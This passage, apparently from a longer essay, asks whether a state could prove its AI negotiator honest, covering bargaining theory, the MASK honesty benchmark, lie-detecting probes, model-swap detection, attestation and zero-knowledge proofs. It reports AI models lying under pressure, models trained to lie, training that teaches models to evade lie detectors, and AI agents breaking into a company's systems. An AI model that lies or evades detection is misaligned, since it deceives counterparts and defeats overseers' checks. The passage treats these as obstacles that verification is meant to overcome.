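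However, A would rather bind itself to a demand than to honesty. If it could lock its agent to reject anything under 8, B would have to choose between keeping 2 and fighting for 2, and A could get 8 whether it was strong or weak. A government that can make credible commitments therefore needs a reason to commit to honesty. Some governments may also value uncertainty for its own sake. Meirowitz and Sartori (2008) show in *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* that states have an incentive to keep each other guessing about their exact military capacity, even though doing so risks war.

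How much A loses by being honest also depends on what B already believes. If B thinks the chance that A is strong is at least two-thirds, and learns nothing more about A, it offers 6. Suppose the chance is 80%. B then always offers 6, there is no war, and a weak A gets 4 more than it could get by fighting. If A used a truthful agent, A's average would fall from 6 to 5.2 and B's would rise from 4 to 4.8. Honesty prevents no wars here and only moves 0.8 from A to B, so B cannot compensate A for agreeing and still come out ahead.

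A reasons this way before it learns whether it is strong. If B waits until A knows, it can get the commitment by offering a token payment to any A that adopts a truthful agent. A strong A accepts, since it loses nothing by being truthful. B can then infer that an A that refuses is weak, and will offer it only 2, so a weak A may as well take the payment too. A government that would have demanded 0.8 in advance ends up making the same commitment for a token payment. A government that expects its rivals to overestimate it should therefore settle its policy on honesty commitments before it knows its position in a particular dispute, and make that policy hard to reopen.

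All of this assumes that the commitment also covers what A tells its agent. Otherwise, a weak A could mislead the agent, as Washington misled Stevenson.

### What silence gives away

A's agent in the example must answer and may not lie. An ordinary honesty rule only forbids lying, so an agent bound by it could stay silent. Whether this difference matters depends on what the other side infers from silence.

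A government that can prove what it knows can reveal all of it even by staying silent. Suppose the downstream ministry will buy water for next season and pays more the fuller it believes the upstream reservoir to be. Every level from 0 to 100 is equally likely, and the upstream government can prove the true one. If the ministry took silence to mean an average level of 50, every government with more than 50 would prove its level. Silence would then imply a level between 0 and 50, or 25 on average, so governments with more than 25 would prove theirs too. This continues until only a government with an empty reservoir has nothing to gain by proving its level. Economists call this unravelling. Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024), in *From Design to Disclosure*, trace it to papers that Grossman and Milgrom each published in 1981, in which speakers cannot lie but can withhold information.

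Unravelling stops early if the speaker might have an innocent reason for silence, such as not having the evidence. Ali and colleagues credit this case to Dye. Suppose there is an even chance that the upstream agent has no reservoir figure to give. Then governments with levels below about 41 stay silent, and the ministry treats silence as a level of about 41. A government could exploit this by sometimes leaving the figure out of its agent's files and letting everyone know it does.

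Unravelling may not happen at all if the speaker gains nothing from being understood. In the division example, a strong A that proves its strength is offered 6, the same as it would get from war. Ali and colleagues study this kind of bargaining, in which the side that hears the evidence makes the offer and keeps any gain the evidence creates. A ban on falsehoods may therefore change nothing. A's agent can decline to answer every time, B offers 2, and war still follows 30% of the time. A duty to disclose would prevent those wars.

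B could also prevent them without such a duty by promising 7 to any A that proves it is strong. B would keep 3, more than the 2 it gets from war. A strong A would then prove its strength, and B would know that a silent A was weak. But once A has supplied its proof, B would rather offer 6, so B's promise has to be binding too.

Alternatively, A could bind its agent to a policy about when to stay silent. Suppose the agent always declines to answer when A is strong. When A is weak, the agent admits it 79% of the time and declines to answer the other 21%, and a random draw that A cannot influence decides which. If the agent declines to answer, B puts the chance that A is strong at just over two-thirds and offers 6. The agent never says anything false and there is never a war, but this time A gets nearly all the gain.

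| What binds the two sides | A expects | B expects | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.2 | 6.2 | 30% |
| A's agent must disclose its value | 3.2 | 6.8 | 0% |
| A's agent may not lie, and always stays silent | 3.2 | 6.2 | 30% |
| A's agent may not lie, and B must pay 7 for proof of strength | 3.5 | 6.5 | 0% |
| A's agent may not lie, and follows the 21% policy | 3.8 | 6.2 | 0% |

The 21% policy has to be locked in because a weak A would prefer its agent to stay silent every time. Ali and colleagues prove that in a broad class of bargaining problems, the informed side can do almost as well without committing to a policy, by making true but vague statements. Suppose a weak A's value for war can be anything from 1.9 to 2.1, instead of exactly 2. "War is worth at least 2.06 to us" is then true of every strong A and of the top fifth of weak ones. B cannot tell these states apart,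 so it puts the chance that A is strong at 68% and offers 6. The other weak states can't make the same statement because it would be false. This is only one possible equilibrium. In others A reveals everything or nothing, and a ban on falsehoods does not determine which equilibrium the two sides reach.

The choice between the two rules therefore partly determines who benefits. A duty to disclose ends the wars but gives the savings to the other side. A ban on falsehoods might do nothing, or it might end the wars and let the speaker keep the savings. Governments would find the ban easier to accept, but a downstream ministry that pays for an honesty commitment should check which rule the commitment imposes.

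The power to commit can also reduce what a speaker reveals. Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego's *Rules and Commitment in Communication* predicts that speakers whose messages cannot be verified can use commitment to become believable. When messages can be verified, listeners would otherwise assume the worst about anything left unsaid, which pushes speakers to disclose it, and commitment lets them withhold some of it. In the paper's experiment, people responded to commitment broadly as the theory predicts, although some senders adjusted too little and communicated too much.

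A duty to disclose can also expose more than the fact in question. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, describe two countries on the verge of war over territory. One could prove that its army is strong by admitting inspectors, but they would also learn which of two places is its weak point. Without that knowledge, its rival would not risk a surprise attack, because it would lose more by attacking the wrong place than it would gain by attacking the right one. The strong country therefore keeps the inspectors out, and if its rival thought its army was probably weak, the two go to war.

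### Commitments that the other side cannot see

These calculations assume that B knows A's agent is bound. If B cannot see the agent's instructions, A can promise a truthful agent and send an ordinary one. In the ultimatum game experiment in *Lying about Delegation* (2015), proposers could make the decision themselves or delegate it to a third party, and the responder could not check which they had done. A significant number of proposers made the decision themselves but claimed to have delegated it. A government that says its AI negotiator runs on fixed instructions would face the same temptation.

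In *Game-Playing Agents*, Katz (1991) asked whether a contract between a principal and an agent can bind the principal when the other side cannot see it. Katz found that it cannot if everyone knows that the principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort, and that some contract would get the agent to do exactly what the principal wants, but that it may if these conditions fail. An employee with opinions and a career to protect may be hard to control, and the other side can rely on that. An obedient AI negotiator is close to the case in which a hidden contract does not bind the principal, because the ministry using it can make it behave however it likes.

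Fershtman and Kalai (1997), in *Unobserved Delegation*, are more optimistic and describe situations in which a principal gains from delegating even though the other side can't see it. Whether the principal gains depends on whether it gives the agent instructions or incentives, whether the parties may meet again, and how likely the other side is to observe the delegation. But delegating unobserved can also hurt the principal. In an ultimatum game in Fershtman and Gneezy's *Strategic Delegation* (2001), responders who did so ended up with a smaller share, because proposers expected the delegates to accept tougher offers. State A is the responder in the division example, so it may do worse by sending an agent that B knows nothing about.

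In theory, the advantage of committing first disappears if the other side's observation of the commitment is even slightly noisy (Bagwell 1995, *Commitment and observability in games*). Suppose the downstream ministry is certain that the upstream government always installs an honest agent, and it tests each agent with a check that is right 99% of the time. If an agent fails, the ministry blames the check because it is already certain that the agent is honest. The upstream government could therefore install a dishonest agent without consequences, and it would do so, so the ministry was wrong to be certain.

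The argument is valid but depends on the upstream government doing the same thing every time. Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, show that Bagwell's game always has another equilibrium, in which players sometimes vary their choices and which comes close to perfect commitment when the noise is small. If the upstream government installs a dishonest agent 2% of the time, a failed check means a two-in-three chance that the agent is dishonest. The ministry then has good reason to act on a failed check, which keeps cheating rare. Commitment also seems to work with real players. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* reports an experiment on four versions of a similar game with signals of different quality, in which the behaviour of experienced players did not support Bagwell's result.

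The cost of checking raises a similar difficulty. If the downstream ministry is sure of what it will find, it won't pay to check, and the upstream government can cheat unobserved. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, even a small cost of observing the first move leaves both sides with the same payoffs as if nobody could observe it. Commitment regains its value if the players are not fully rational. A ministry could also avoid the problem by making checks a standing legal requirement, so that no official has to decide each year whether a check is worth the money.

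### Agents that read each other's code

One program can read another's text, whereas people can't inspect an ambassador's mind. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) applies this ability to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In an ordinary single round, both defect. In the paper's version, each player submits a program that can compare its own text with the other's. If both submit the same program, which cooperates when the two texts are identical and defects otherwise, both cooperate. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and that player does worse, so neither has a reason to switch.

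Programs of this kind can achieve in one round what reputation achieves over many, because they punish cheating in the same round it occurs. Tennenholtz proves that they can support any achievable outcome that gives each player at least the lowest payoff the others could force on that player.

Two governments could apply the idea to honesty by instructing their agents to disclose their limits only to an agent with the same instructions. Neither would then have to go first. But a single extra space in one program would make the match fail, and two ministries are unlikely to run identical software. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposed a program that responds to the other program's behaviour rather than its text. With some small probability, it cooperates outright. Otherwise it simulates the other program to see how that program would treat it, and does the same. The small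 chance of cooperating outright keeps two such programs from simulating each other forever. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, also favour programs that simulate their opponents, because such programs respond the same way to any two opponents that behave alike.

DiGiovanni and Clifton use programs to solve the problem of the weak point. Each country's program discloses its secrets only to a program that is committed to an agreed settlement. The strong country can then prove its strength to an opponent that has already ruled out the surprise attack. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that arrangements like this can support efficient outcomes, which in this case means no war. They describe such transparency as out of reach for current systems and offer it as an upper limit on what cooperation could achieve.

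### When a rival can only run a copy

Reading a language model's weights reveals far less than reading a short program, so a rival might have to run a copy of an AI negotiator to learn what it will do. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can pay to simulate the other. In its main example, Alice can entrust $100,000 to a company's AI. If the AI behaves, Alice and the company each gain $25,000. If the company has told it to steal, Alice loses everything and the company takes $150,000. If she can't simulate the AI, Alice keeps her money.

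Suppose Alice can pay $7,000 to simulate the AI and find out what it will do. If she always paid, the company would never cheat, and she would be wasting her money. In the useful equilibrium, she simulates five times in six and trusts the company without checking the rest of the time, while the company cheats 7% of the time. Alice gains $16,250 on average and the company $25,000. Making simulation cheaper would reduce cheating without changing how often she simulates. If it cost only $1,000, the company would cheat only 1% of the time. There is also an equilibrium in which the company usually cheats and Alice walks away without simulating.

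Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulation that takes few resources can help both players whenever a lack of trust is the only obstacle to cooperation. In other games it can hurt one player or both. In one example, one business partner could simulate the other's choice of password and steal the profits. The other partner foresees this and refuses to go into business.

If B could run a copy of A's agent, it could offer the copy 2, then 3, then 4, and see when it accepted. B would learn A's limit without asking, just as if A had a duty to disclose it. A government might therefore refuse to let a rival simulate its agent, even if the agent was perfectly honest. It would be safer to let the rival test a copy that had the honesty rule but not the real limit, though the rival would need to know that the copy was otherwise the same as the real agent.

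Simulation also loses much of its value if the agent makes random choices that nobody can predict. In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) consider a simulator who learns how often an agent will cheat but not whether it will cheat this time. In their version of the investment game, Alice gains 20 if the agent behaves and loses 100 if it cheats, so once she has paid for the simulation she will trust any agent that behaves at least 83.3% of the time. The other player has no reason to send an agent that behaves more often than that. But trusting an agent that only just meets the threshold gains Alice nothing on average, so she can't recover the cost of simulating it. She therefore doesn't simulate, and because the agent would then cheat, she doesn't invest.

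The same thing can happen in the division example. Suppose A's agent always says "strong" when A is strong, and also says it in 21% of the cases when A is weak. If B knew this rate, it would still offer 6 whenever it heard "strong", and would end up with 6.2, the same as if it ignored A. B would therefore gain nothing by measuring the rate. But if B does not measure it, A's agent may as well lie whenever A is weak, and the two sides again go to war 30% of the time.

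Kovařík and colleagues find that simulation becomes useful again if Alice can partially trust the agent without it knowing. If partial trust gains her 10 when the agent behaves and loses her 25 when it doesn't, she will fully trust only an agent that behaves at least 88% of the time, which leaves her enough profit to pay for a cheap simulation. A downstream ministry might do something similar by quietly storing some water. It could also insist on an agent whose random draws it can reproduce, so that a copy would give the same answers as the original.

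### Who holds the key?

*Persuasion for the Long Run* (Best and Quigley, 2017) shows that a government that cannot bind its agent generally cannot get the same results by protecting its reputation. In the paper's model, a patient speaker talks to a series of listeners who each care only about the present. The speaker can do as well through reputation as through commitment only if listeners monitor it perfectly and its best policy is to always send the same message for a given fact.

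A's 21% policy does not meet the second condition, because a weak A sometimes admits its weakness and sometimes stays silent. Even if B always learned afterwards that A had been weak, it could not tell whether the random draw had required A's silence or A had chosen it for its own benefit. B would have to punish some permitted silences to discourage self-serving ones, which would hurt both sides. The published version, *Persuasion for the long run*, finds that this loss disappears if the public record contains only coarse summary statistics instead of every past message. A river commission might therefore publish whether A's silences had stayed within the agreed rate over several years, and keep the individual cases private.

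A binding commitment does not remove the need for reputation, because somebody has to be able to change the agent's instructions when the law changes or the software breaks. If the upstream ministry can do this alone, the downstream ministry has to trust it not to, which is the problem the commitment was supposed to solve. Schelling imagined institutions that would specialise in holding other people's commitments and would depend for their success on a reputation for never renegotiating them. A river commission that held the only key to the agent's instructions would be such an institution. It would gain nothing from a false red line, it could outlast many ministers and models, and every state on the river would notice if it gave in to one of them. The downstream ministry would then depend more on the commission's reputation than on the upstream government's.

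## Could a state prove that its AI negotiator is honest?

Even if a river commission held the only key to the upstream government's AI negotiator, the downstream delegate would want to know that the system behind the lock was honest. "Our AI negotiator is honest" is really five claims, and each needs its own evidence:

1. The model that inspectors tested does not lie.
2. The tested model is the one speaking in the talks.
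3. Its instructions do not permit it to lie.
4. Nobody has falsified its briefing.
5. None of this changes while the talks go on.

If any of the five claims is false, the delegate may hear a lie. A delegate who is 95% sure of each claim, with independent doubts about each, should be only about 77% sure that all five are true. To be 95% sure of all five, the delegate would have to be about 99% sure of each. By late 2026, engineers could give good evidence of which model was running and which instructions it had. They had much weaker evidence that a model would not lie, and no technical way to show that its briefing was true.

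### Measuring honesty apart from accuracy

A test of honesty has to compare what a model says with what it believes, not with the truth. If an AI negotiator believes that a reservoir is full but says it is half empty, it has lied, even if a leak has half emptied the reservoir.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) built a test on this principle in *The MASK Benchmark*. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a checkable fact, such as the American poverty rate in 2020. The researchers ask a model about the fact several times in neutral terms and treat a consistent answer as its belief. Then they give it a reason to say something else, for instance by having it write a press statement for someone the truth would embarrass. They count a lie only if the model contradicts its belief, not if it dodges the question or leaves something out. An AI negotiator that declined to discuss its limit would therefore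 pass, as it would under an ordinary honesty rule.

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models and listed lying rates for ten of them, ranging from 27% of examples for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Models trained with more computing power knew more facts but tended to be less honest, so a ministry can't assume that a more capable negotiator is more truthful. Another language model scored the responses and agreed with human judges 86% of the time, which is not accurate enough to distinguish two models with similar scores.

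Some later models did much better. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a guide to one of Anthropic's safety reports, gives MASK honesty rates of 89% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 90% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) used a version of the score that counts only cases where the testers could tell what the model knew. On that version, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 88%, but the other models in the comparison scored only about 45%. But Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than the company's other recent models, and more often followed instructions to assert claims it knew were false. Inspectors would therefore have to test every new version, even if the company's last model did well.

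Even 95.4% is low for diplomacy. Suppose the remaining 4.6% are all lies, and a round of talks gives the AI negotiator 20 occasions when a lie would help. If it lies at that rate each time, the chance of at least one lie is about 61%.

Inspectors could set a stricter standard with tests of their own. If a model tells no lies in 300 tests, they can be 95% confident that it lies in fewer than 1% of similar cases. To bring that down to 0.1%, they would need about 3,000 tests without a lie. But it is difficult to make the tests similar to real negotiations. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six types of scenario in MASK. In one, which resembles the river talks, the model privately receives facts and encouragement to tell the user a different story. But that scenario is a single exchange, while treaty talks may last months.

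Little evidence exists on whether MASK scores predict conduct in longer encounters. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compared the scores of 12 models with how often they won as impostors in a game of deception, and found no statistically significant relationship. GPT-5 had a high honesty score and won about as often as the average model, so a high score does not guarantee that a model is bad at deceiving. These results are only weak evidence against MASK, because the sample was small and a model that lies when a game's rules require it may be honest elsewhere.

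### What lie detectors can read

Tests before the talks can't show whether the red line at 30 is a lie, but lie detectors are meant to judge single statements like that one. Some detectors read a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it composes an answer. Researchers train a small program, called a probe, to find patterns in those numbers that separate lies from honest statements. Other detectors use the model's output. They ask follow-up questions such as "Did you lie?", measure how likely the model is to give each possible reply, or read the reasoning it writes before it answers.

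Researchers usually report a score called AUROC, which is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest statement. Another common score, balanced accuracy, is the average of the share of lies that the detector catches and the share of honest statements that it clears. Guessing scores 0.5 on both, and a perfect detector scores 1.

In 2025 Kretschmar and colleagues released Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest answers from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that lie detectors did little better than guessing in many of the benchmark's settings. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the detectors failed most often when nothing in the conversation gave the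 lie away.

Work in 2026 suggests that many detectors learn to recognise one kind of lie rather than lying in general. Goyal and colleagues trained probes on models told to deceive people about simple facts, then tested the probes on other lies, such as a model's false claim not to know something. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (2026), Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues trained models on half of their lie types to judge whether they had lied, then tested them on the other half. Cooney and colleagues compared lies models told on instruction with lies trained into them. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) compared lies told on instruction with lies nobody had asked for.

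| Source | Easier lies | Harder lies | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goyal and colleagues | Familiar type: 0.99 | New types: 0.67 | AUROC |
| Hopkins and colleagues | Familiar types: 0.95 | New types: 0.70 to 0.75 | AUROC |
| Cooney and colleagues | On instruction: 0.81 to 0.85 | Built in by training: 0.50 to 0.65 | Balanced accuracy |
| *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* | On instruction: 0.90 to 1.00 | Unprompted: 0.53 to 0.72 | AUROC |

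The last row matters most for the river. If an upstream minister orders the AI negotiator to lie, detectors are at their best in catching that kind of lie. But if the minister only tells it to keep the release as low as possible, the AI may state a false red line without being told to, which is closer to the kind of lie they miss.

Part of the trouble is deciding what counts as a lie. When Hopkins and colleagues had a second model recheck their examples, about a quarter of the labels changed. A model playing a company's spokesman may be acting rather than lying, and a model that gives a false reason for its answer may have no access to the true one. Cooney and colleagues found little evidence that most of the models trained to lie in earlier research believed the opposite of what they said, so some detectors may have been counted as failing when there was no lie to detect.

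To avoid that problem, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models that stated their secret in their written reasoning and denied it in their answers. A detector that read the reasoning still scored 0.82, but the researchers acknowledge that their method favoured this detector because they had chosen models whose reasoning revealed the secret. They conclude that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes, but may be useful alongside other evidence.

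*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging results, from more elaborate probes trained on about 163,000 conversations. One test, close to government business, used models developed in China, which sometimes repeat the government's position on sensitive political questions even though they can also give truthful answers. On all but the smallest of the six models tested, every probe separated the false answers from the truthful ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98. However, the test included only answers that another model had judged clearly deceptive or clearly truthful, and many of a real negotiator's statements would fall in between.

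These probes were trained mostly on statements that contradict something earlier in the same conversation. The false red line is such a lie, because the AI negotiator's instructions contain the true limit of 40. Anyone who could read those instructions could catch the lie without a probe, but the delegate can't read them.

A probe also requires access to the model's internals. Goyal and colleagues found that this access could partly make up for a shortage of examples. Detectors given 3,000 conversations, but only the text and the probabilities of its words, averaged 0.90. Detectors given the activations of a single layer averaged 0.92 with 100 conversations and 0.98 with 3,000. Deeper layers added little for most models, so a government might satisfy inspectors without giving them access to the whole system.

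Outside investigators often get much less access. After OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only external investigation, over six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that the researchers could address only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved.

Inspectors would also want to know whether the developer had used a lie detector in training the model. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors Can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) found that this can produce either an honest model or one that evades the detector.

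### Two lies in 200 statements

A lie detector with low error rates can still flag more honest statements than lies, because most statements in a negotiation are honest. Suppose the AI negotiator makes 200 statements and two of them are lies. A detector that catches 90% of lies and wrongly flags 1% of honest statements will flag, on average, 1.8 lies and about 2 of the 198 honest statements, so slightly more than half of the statements it flags will be honest.

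The next table repeats the calculation with rates from three studies. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe caught 94% of a model's false denials in one test, with a 2% false alarm rate. An older probe had a published catch rate of at least 96% with a 1% false alarm rate. Cooney and colleagues found an error in how its makers had set the threshold and lowered the catch rate to 73%. A probe in *AgentDecept* (2026) had an AUROC of 0.979, but at a 1% false alarm rate it caught only 19% of the cases in which an AI agent had falsified something.

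| Lies caught | False alarms | Lies flagged, of 2 | Honest statements flagged, of 198 | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (the example) | 1% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 48% |
| 94% (Hollinsworth and colleagues) | 2% | 1.9 | 4.0 | 32% |
| 73% (the older probe, corrected) | 1% | 1.5 | 2.0 | 43% |
| 19% (*AgentDecept*) | 1% | 0.4 | 2.0 | 16% |

These rates come from very different tasks, none of them a negotiation, so they are only a rough guide to how well a detector would work in treaty talks.

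Such a detector would also hurt an honest government. If all 200 statements are true and false alarms are independent of one another, the detector has an 87% chance of flagging at least one. In the river example, a 5% yearly chance of a false accusation that sticks was already enough to make a lie worth telling. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 5% over 200 statements a year, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about one honest statement in 3,900.

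The detector is much more useful if people treat a flag as a reason to check a statement, not as proof that it is a lie. In the example, it reduces the number of statements to check from 200 to about four, nearly half of which are lies. An unflagged statement has only about a 0.1% chance of being a lie.

It also helps to use the detector where a lie is likely. Suppose the delegate thinks there is a 50% chance that the red line is false. If the detector in the example flags it, the chance rises to 99%. If the detector does not, the chance falls to 9%. With a detector that catches only 19% of lies, the chance would fall only to 45% if the red line was not flagged. A government that wants to prove its honesty needs a clean result to be strong evidence, so the share of lies that a detector misses matters more to that government than the share of honest statements that the detector flags.

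### Is the tested model the one speaking?

A test result showing that a model is honest does not help the delegate if a different model does the negotiating, and a switch can be hard to detect from the outside. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its software screened each request before it reached the model and sent some to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that even professional testers could not readily tell which model they were getting.

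*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines how a customer might catch a supplier that secretly swaps models. Earlier researchers had trained software to recognise models by their writing style, and it told different models apart about 98% of the time. When Cai and colleagues tested the same kind of software on a model and a compressed copy of it, the software did no better than guessing. A negotiator retrained to bluff about a single river might be just as hard to spot, since it would write like the original on everything else.

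Looking for identical answers did not work either. Cai and colleagues sent 100 requests to several suppliers of the same model and also ran the model themselves, with all randomness switched off. The outputs never matched exactly, probably because of differences in hardware and software. The strongest test compared the probabilities that a model assigned to each word, but it requires the customer to have a reference copy of the model and the supplier to reveal the probabilities. Cai and colleagues concluded that no software method reliably catches a supplier determined to cheat.

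Newer tests make fewer assumptions but still make mistakes. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) builds a statistical fingerprint of each model from its answers and uses 16 models from 10 families to check whether an endpoint matches its label. The test in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) flagged a different underlying model 78% of the time. It flagged the same model only 8% of the time after a small change in how randomly the model chose its words, but 61% of the time after a change in its reasoning effort. All these tests need many answers, so the delegate would have almost nothing to analyse if the upstream ministry switched models only for the message stating the red line.

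#### Hashes and attestation

The upstream government could instead offer evidence about the software itself. A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file. Changing even one of a model's billions of weights produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same string. Inspectors could publish the hash of the version they tested without revealing its weights.

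A published hash identifies the tested file, but not the file that a computer in the upstream capital is running. Attestation fills that gap. An attestation is a signed statement from computing hardware about which software it is running. Following the account in Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, it could work like this:

1. The ministry loads the AI negotiator into a protected area of a processor, which isolates it from the rest of the machine.
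2. The hardware calculates a hash of the software as it loads.
3. When the delegate sends a message, the software answers and calculates a hash of the message and the answer together.
4. The hardware signs a document containing both hashes, using a key that the chip's manufacturer or the cloud provider vouches for.
5. The delegate checks the signature, compares the software's hash with the one the inspectors published, and checks that the other hash fits the message sent and the answer received.

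Jin and colleagues made 210 attempts to alter the software, the signed document or the answer, and the checks caught every one. Running an AI agent this way made it about 34% slower on average. Each attestation took a tenth of a second to produce and far less to check. The rented machine cost 19 cents an hour instead of 1 cent. Cai and colleagues measured slowdowns of 3% to 16% for a small model on a single high-end chip. Such delays and expenses hardly matter to a government negotiating a treaty.

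The delegate still has to check what the attestation covers. In Jin and colleagues' experiment, the language model ran on an outside company's computers, so the signed document covered the software around the model but not its weights. To cover the weights as well, the upstream ministry would have to load them into the protected hardware. *Attestable Audits* (2025) also runs the safety tests inside such hardware and publishes the signed results in a public register, so that users can check that the model they are talking to is the one that passed.

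According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the strength of an attestation depends on the hardware's design, up-to-date reference hashes and trust in the hardware's vendor. Both secure hardware and audits have known weaknesses, so an attested pass is strong but not conclusive evidence. The delegate also trusts a chip company instead of the upstream ministry, and a rival state may have its own reasons to resist that.

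#### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust the chip company. The ministry publishes a commitment that, much like a hash, fixes its model's weights without revealing them. Each time the model answers, the ministry also supplies a mathematical proof that the answer came from those weights. The delegate can check the proof without seeing the weights, and faking one would take an impractical amount of computing.

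These proofs are slow to make, though researchers have been speeding them up. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that took about 2,646 seconds per token (a word or part of a word) on a model with 7 billion weights. At that rate, proving a 25-token red line would take about 18 hours, and proving a 2,000-token letter would take about two months. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured a different system, which took 388 seconds to prove one run of a model of the same size and 2.4 seconds to check the proof. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), whose proofs are meant to show how a company trained a model, needed 131 seconds for 512 tokens on a model with 13 billion weights.

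*NanoZK* (2026) saves time by proving each layer of a model separately, so that many computers can work on one answer at once. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes a method that takes only milliseconds, because it reveals selected values inside the model instead of proving every step, but it also shows some of the weights to the person checking.

Diplomats can wait longer for a proof than most customers can, and a ministry could let its AI negotiator talk freely and supply proofs only for the few sentences that state a limit or a fact. Model size is a harder obstacle, because the models in these measurements have at most 13 billion weights, while the open-weight models in Cooney and colleagues' tests had up to a trillion. The proof also shows only that the model the government committed to produced the sentence, so if the upstream government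 commits to a model that lies, it can supply a valid proof with every lie.

### Instructions that contain a secret

Once inspectors have approved a set of instructions, a computer can easily check that nobody has altered it. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes and simulates a design in which software compares an agent's model, its tools and a hash of its instructions with the approved versions, and blocks the agent from running if anything differs.

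The upstream government's instructions contain the number 40, which it needs to keep secret. It could split them into public rules, which the delegate reads, and a sealed briefing, for which the delegate sees only a hash. If the ministry hashed the number alone, the delegate could find it by hashing every number from 0 to 100 and seeing which one matched. The ministry would therefore have to add a long random string to the briefing before hashing it.

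The delegate would then worry about what else the sealed part contained, since it might include an order to ignore the public rules. Jin and colleagues studied a similar problem, in which companies want to show that their agents are safe without revealing how they work. In their system, a public program surrounds the private agent and checks its output before it leaves the protected hardware. In the river example, a public program could compare each draft message with the sealed limit and block any draft that misstated it. The delegate would know that every message had passed the check, without learning the limit.

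The usefulness of such a proof depends on the checking program. Jin and colleagues used one that looks up factual claims on the web. It caught 81% of false claims but also rejected 39% of true ones. Comparing a message with a single sealed number should be easier, though a vague hint that 30 is "about as far as we can go" might still pass. Jin and colleagues warn that proving a check ran does not prove the agent is safe.

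Telling a model to be honest doesn't make it honest either. *The MASK Benchmark* included a trial in which models were told to always be honest. According to its authors' summary, honesty improved by about 12%, but many lies remained. Köbis and colleagues found much the same with bans on cheating. Inspectors therefore learn little by testing a model and reading its rules separately. They should test the model while it is running under those rules, using mock briefings with goals as aggressive as those the real briefing is likely to set.

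The upstream government could also promise to open the sealed briefing some years after the talks, so that anyone could compare the limit in it with what the AI negotiator had said. If exposure were certain instead of 50% likely, the expected loss in the river example would double from 4.5 to 9. The threat of permanent distrust would then outweigh the gain of 3 even if the briefing stayed sealed for ten years longer than in that example. If the government refused to open it on the agreed date, it would have to expect its rival to assume that the negotiator had lied. But the briefing would show only what the ministry had written down, which might not be what the cabinet would have accepted.

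### Why a signed briefing can be false

The ministry digitally signs a document with a key that it keeps secret, and anyone can use the matching public key to check that the signature is genuine and that nobody has changed the document since. If the upstream water ministry signs a file saying that its reservoir is half empty, the delegate can be confident that the file came from the ministry, but the signature doesn't show whether the reservoir is actually half empty.

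*Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) describes a similar gap for the agents themselves. A valid credential establishes who an agent is, but the agent may still be running a compromised model. Only attestation shows what the agent is running, and even attestation doesn't show whether the documents the agent reads are true.

Honesty tests and lie detectors would not help either, because an AI negotiator that believed a false briefing would repeat it sincerely, as Adlai Stevenson did.

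The evidence has to come from outside the briefing. For the reservoir, the delegate could ask for satellite images, or for signed readings from gauges that the river commission owns. A signature again proves only where a reading came from, so somebody would have to guard the gauge. The delegate could also look for places where a false figure would have hurt the upstream government itself, such as the forecasts it gave its own dam operators and power companies. Files it signed before the dispute began are more persuasive than those it signed the week before the talks, because it had less reason to falsify the earlier ones.

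A negotiating limit cannot be checked from outside in this way. It is whatever the cabinet would accept, and ministers may not know that themselves until they have to decide. The best the upstream government can do is make misstating the limit riskier, for example by having the foreign minister personally sign a statement that 30 is the cabinet's true limit. If that statement were false and the minutes leaked, they would expose the minister as well as the state. The delegate therefore still has to rely on a person's word, and judge it by the speaker's record and by what the speaker stands to lose.

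### Changes during the talks

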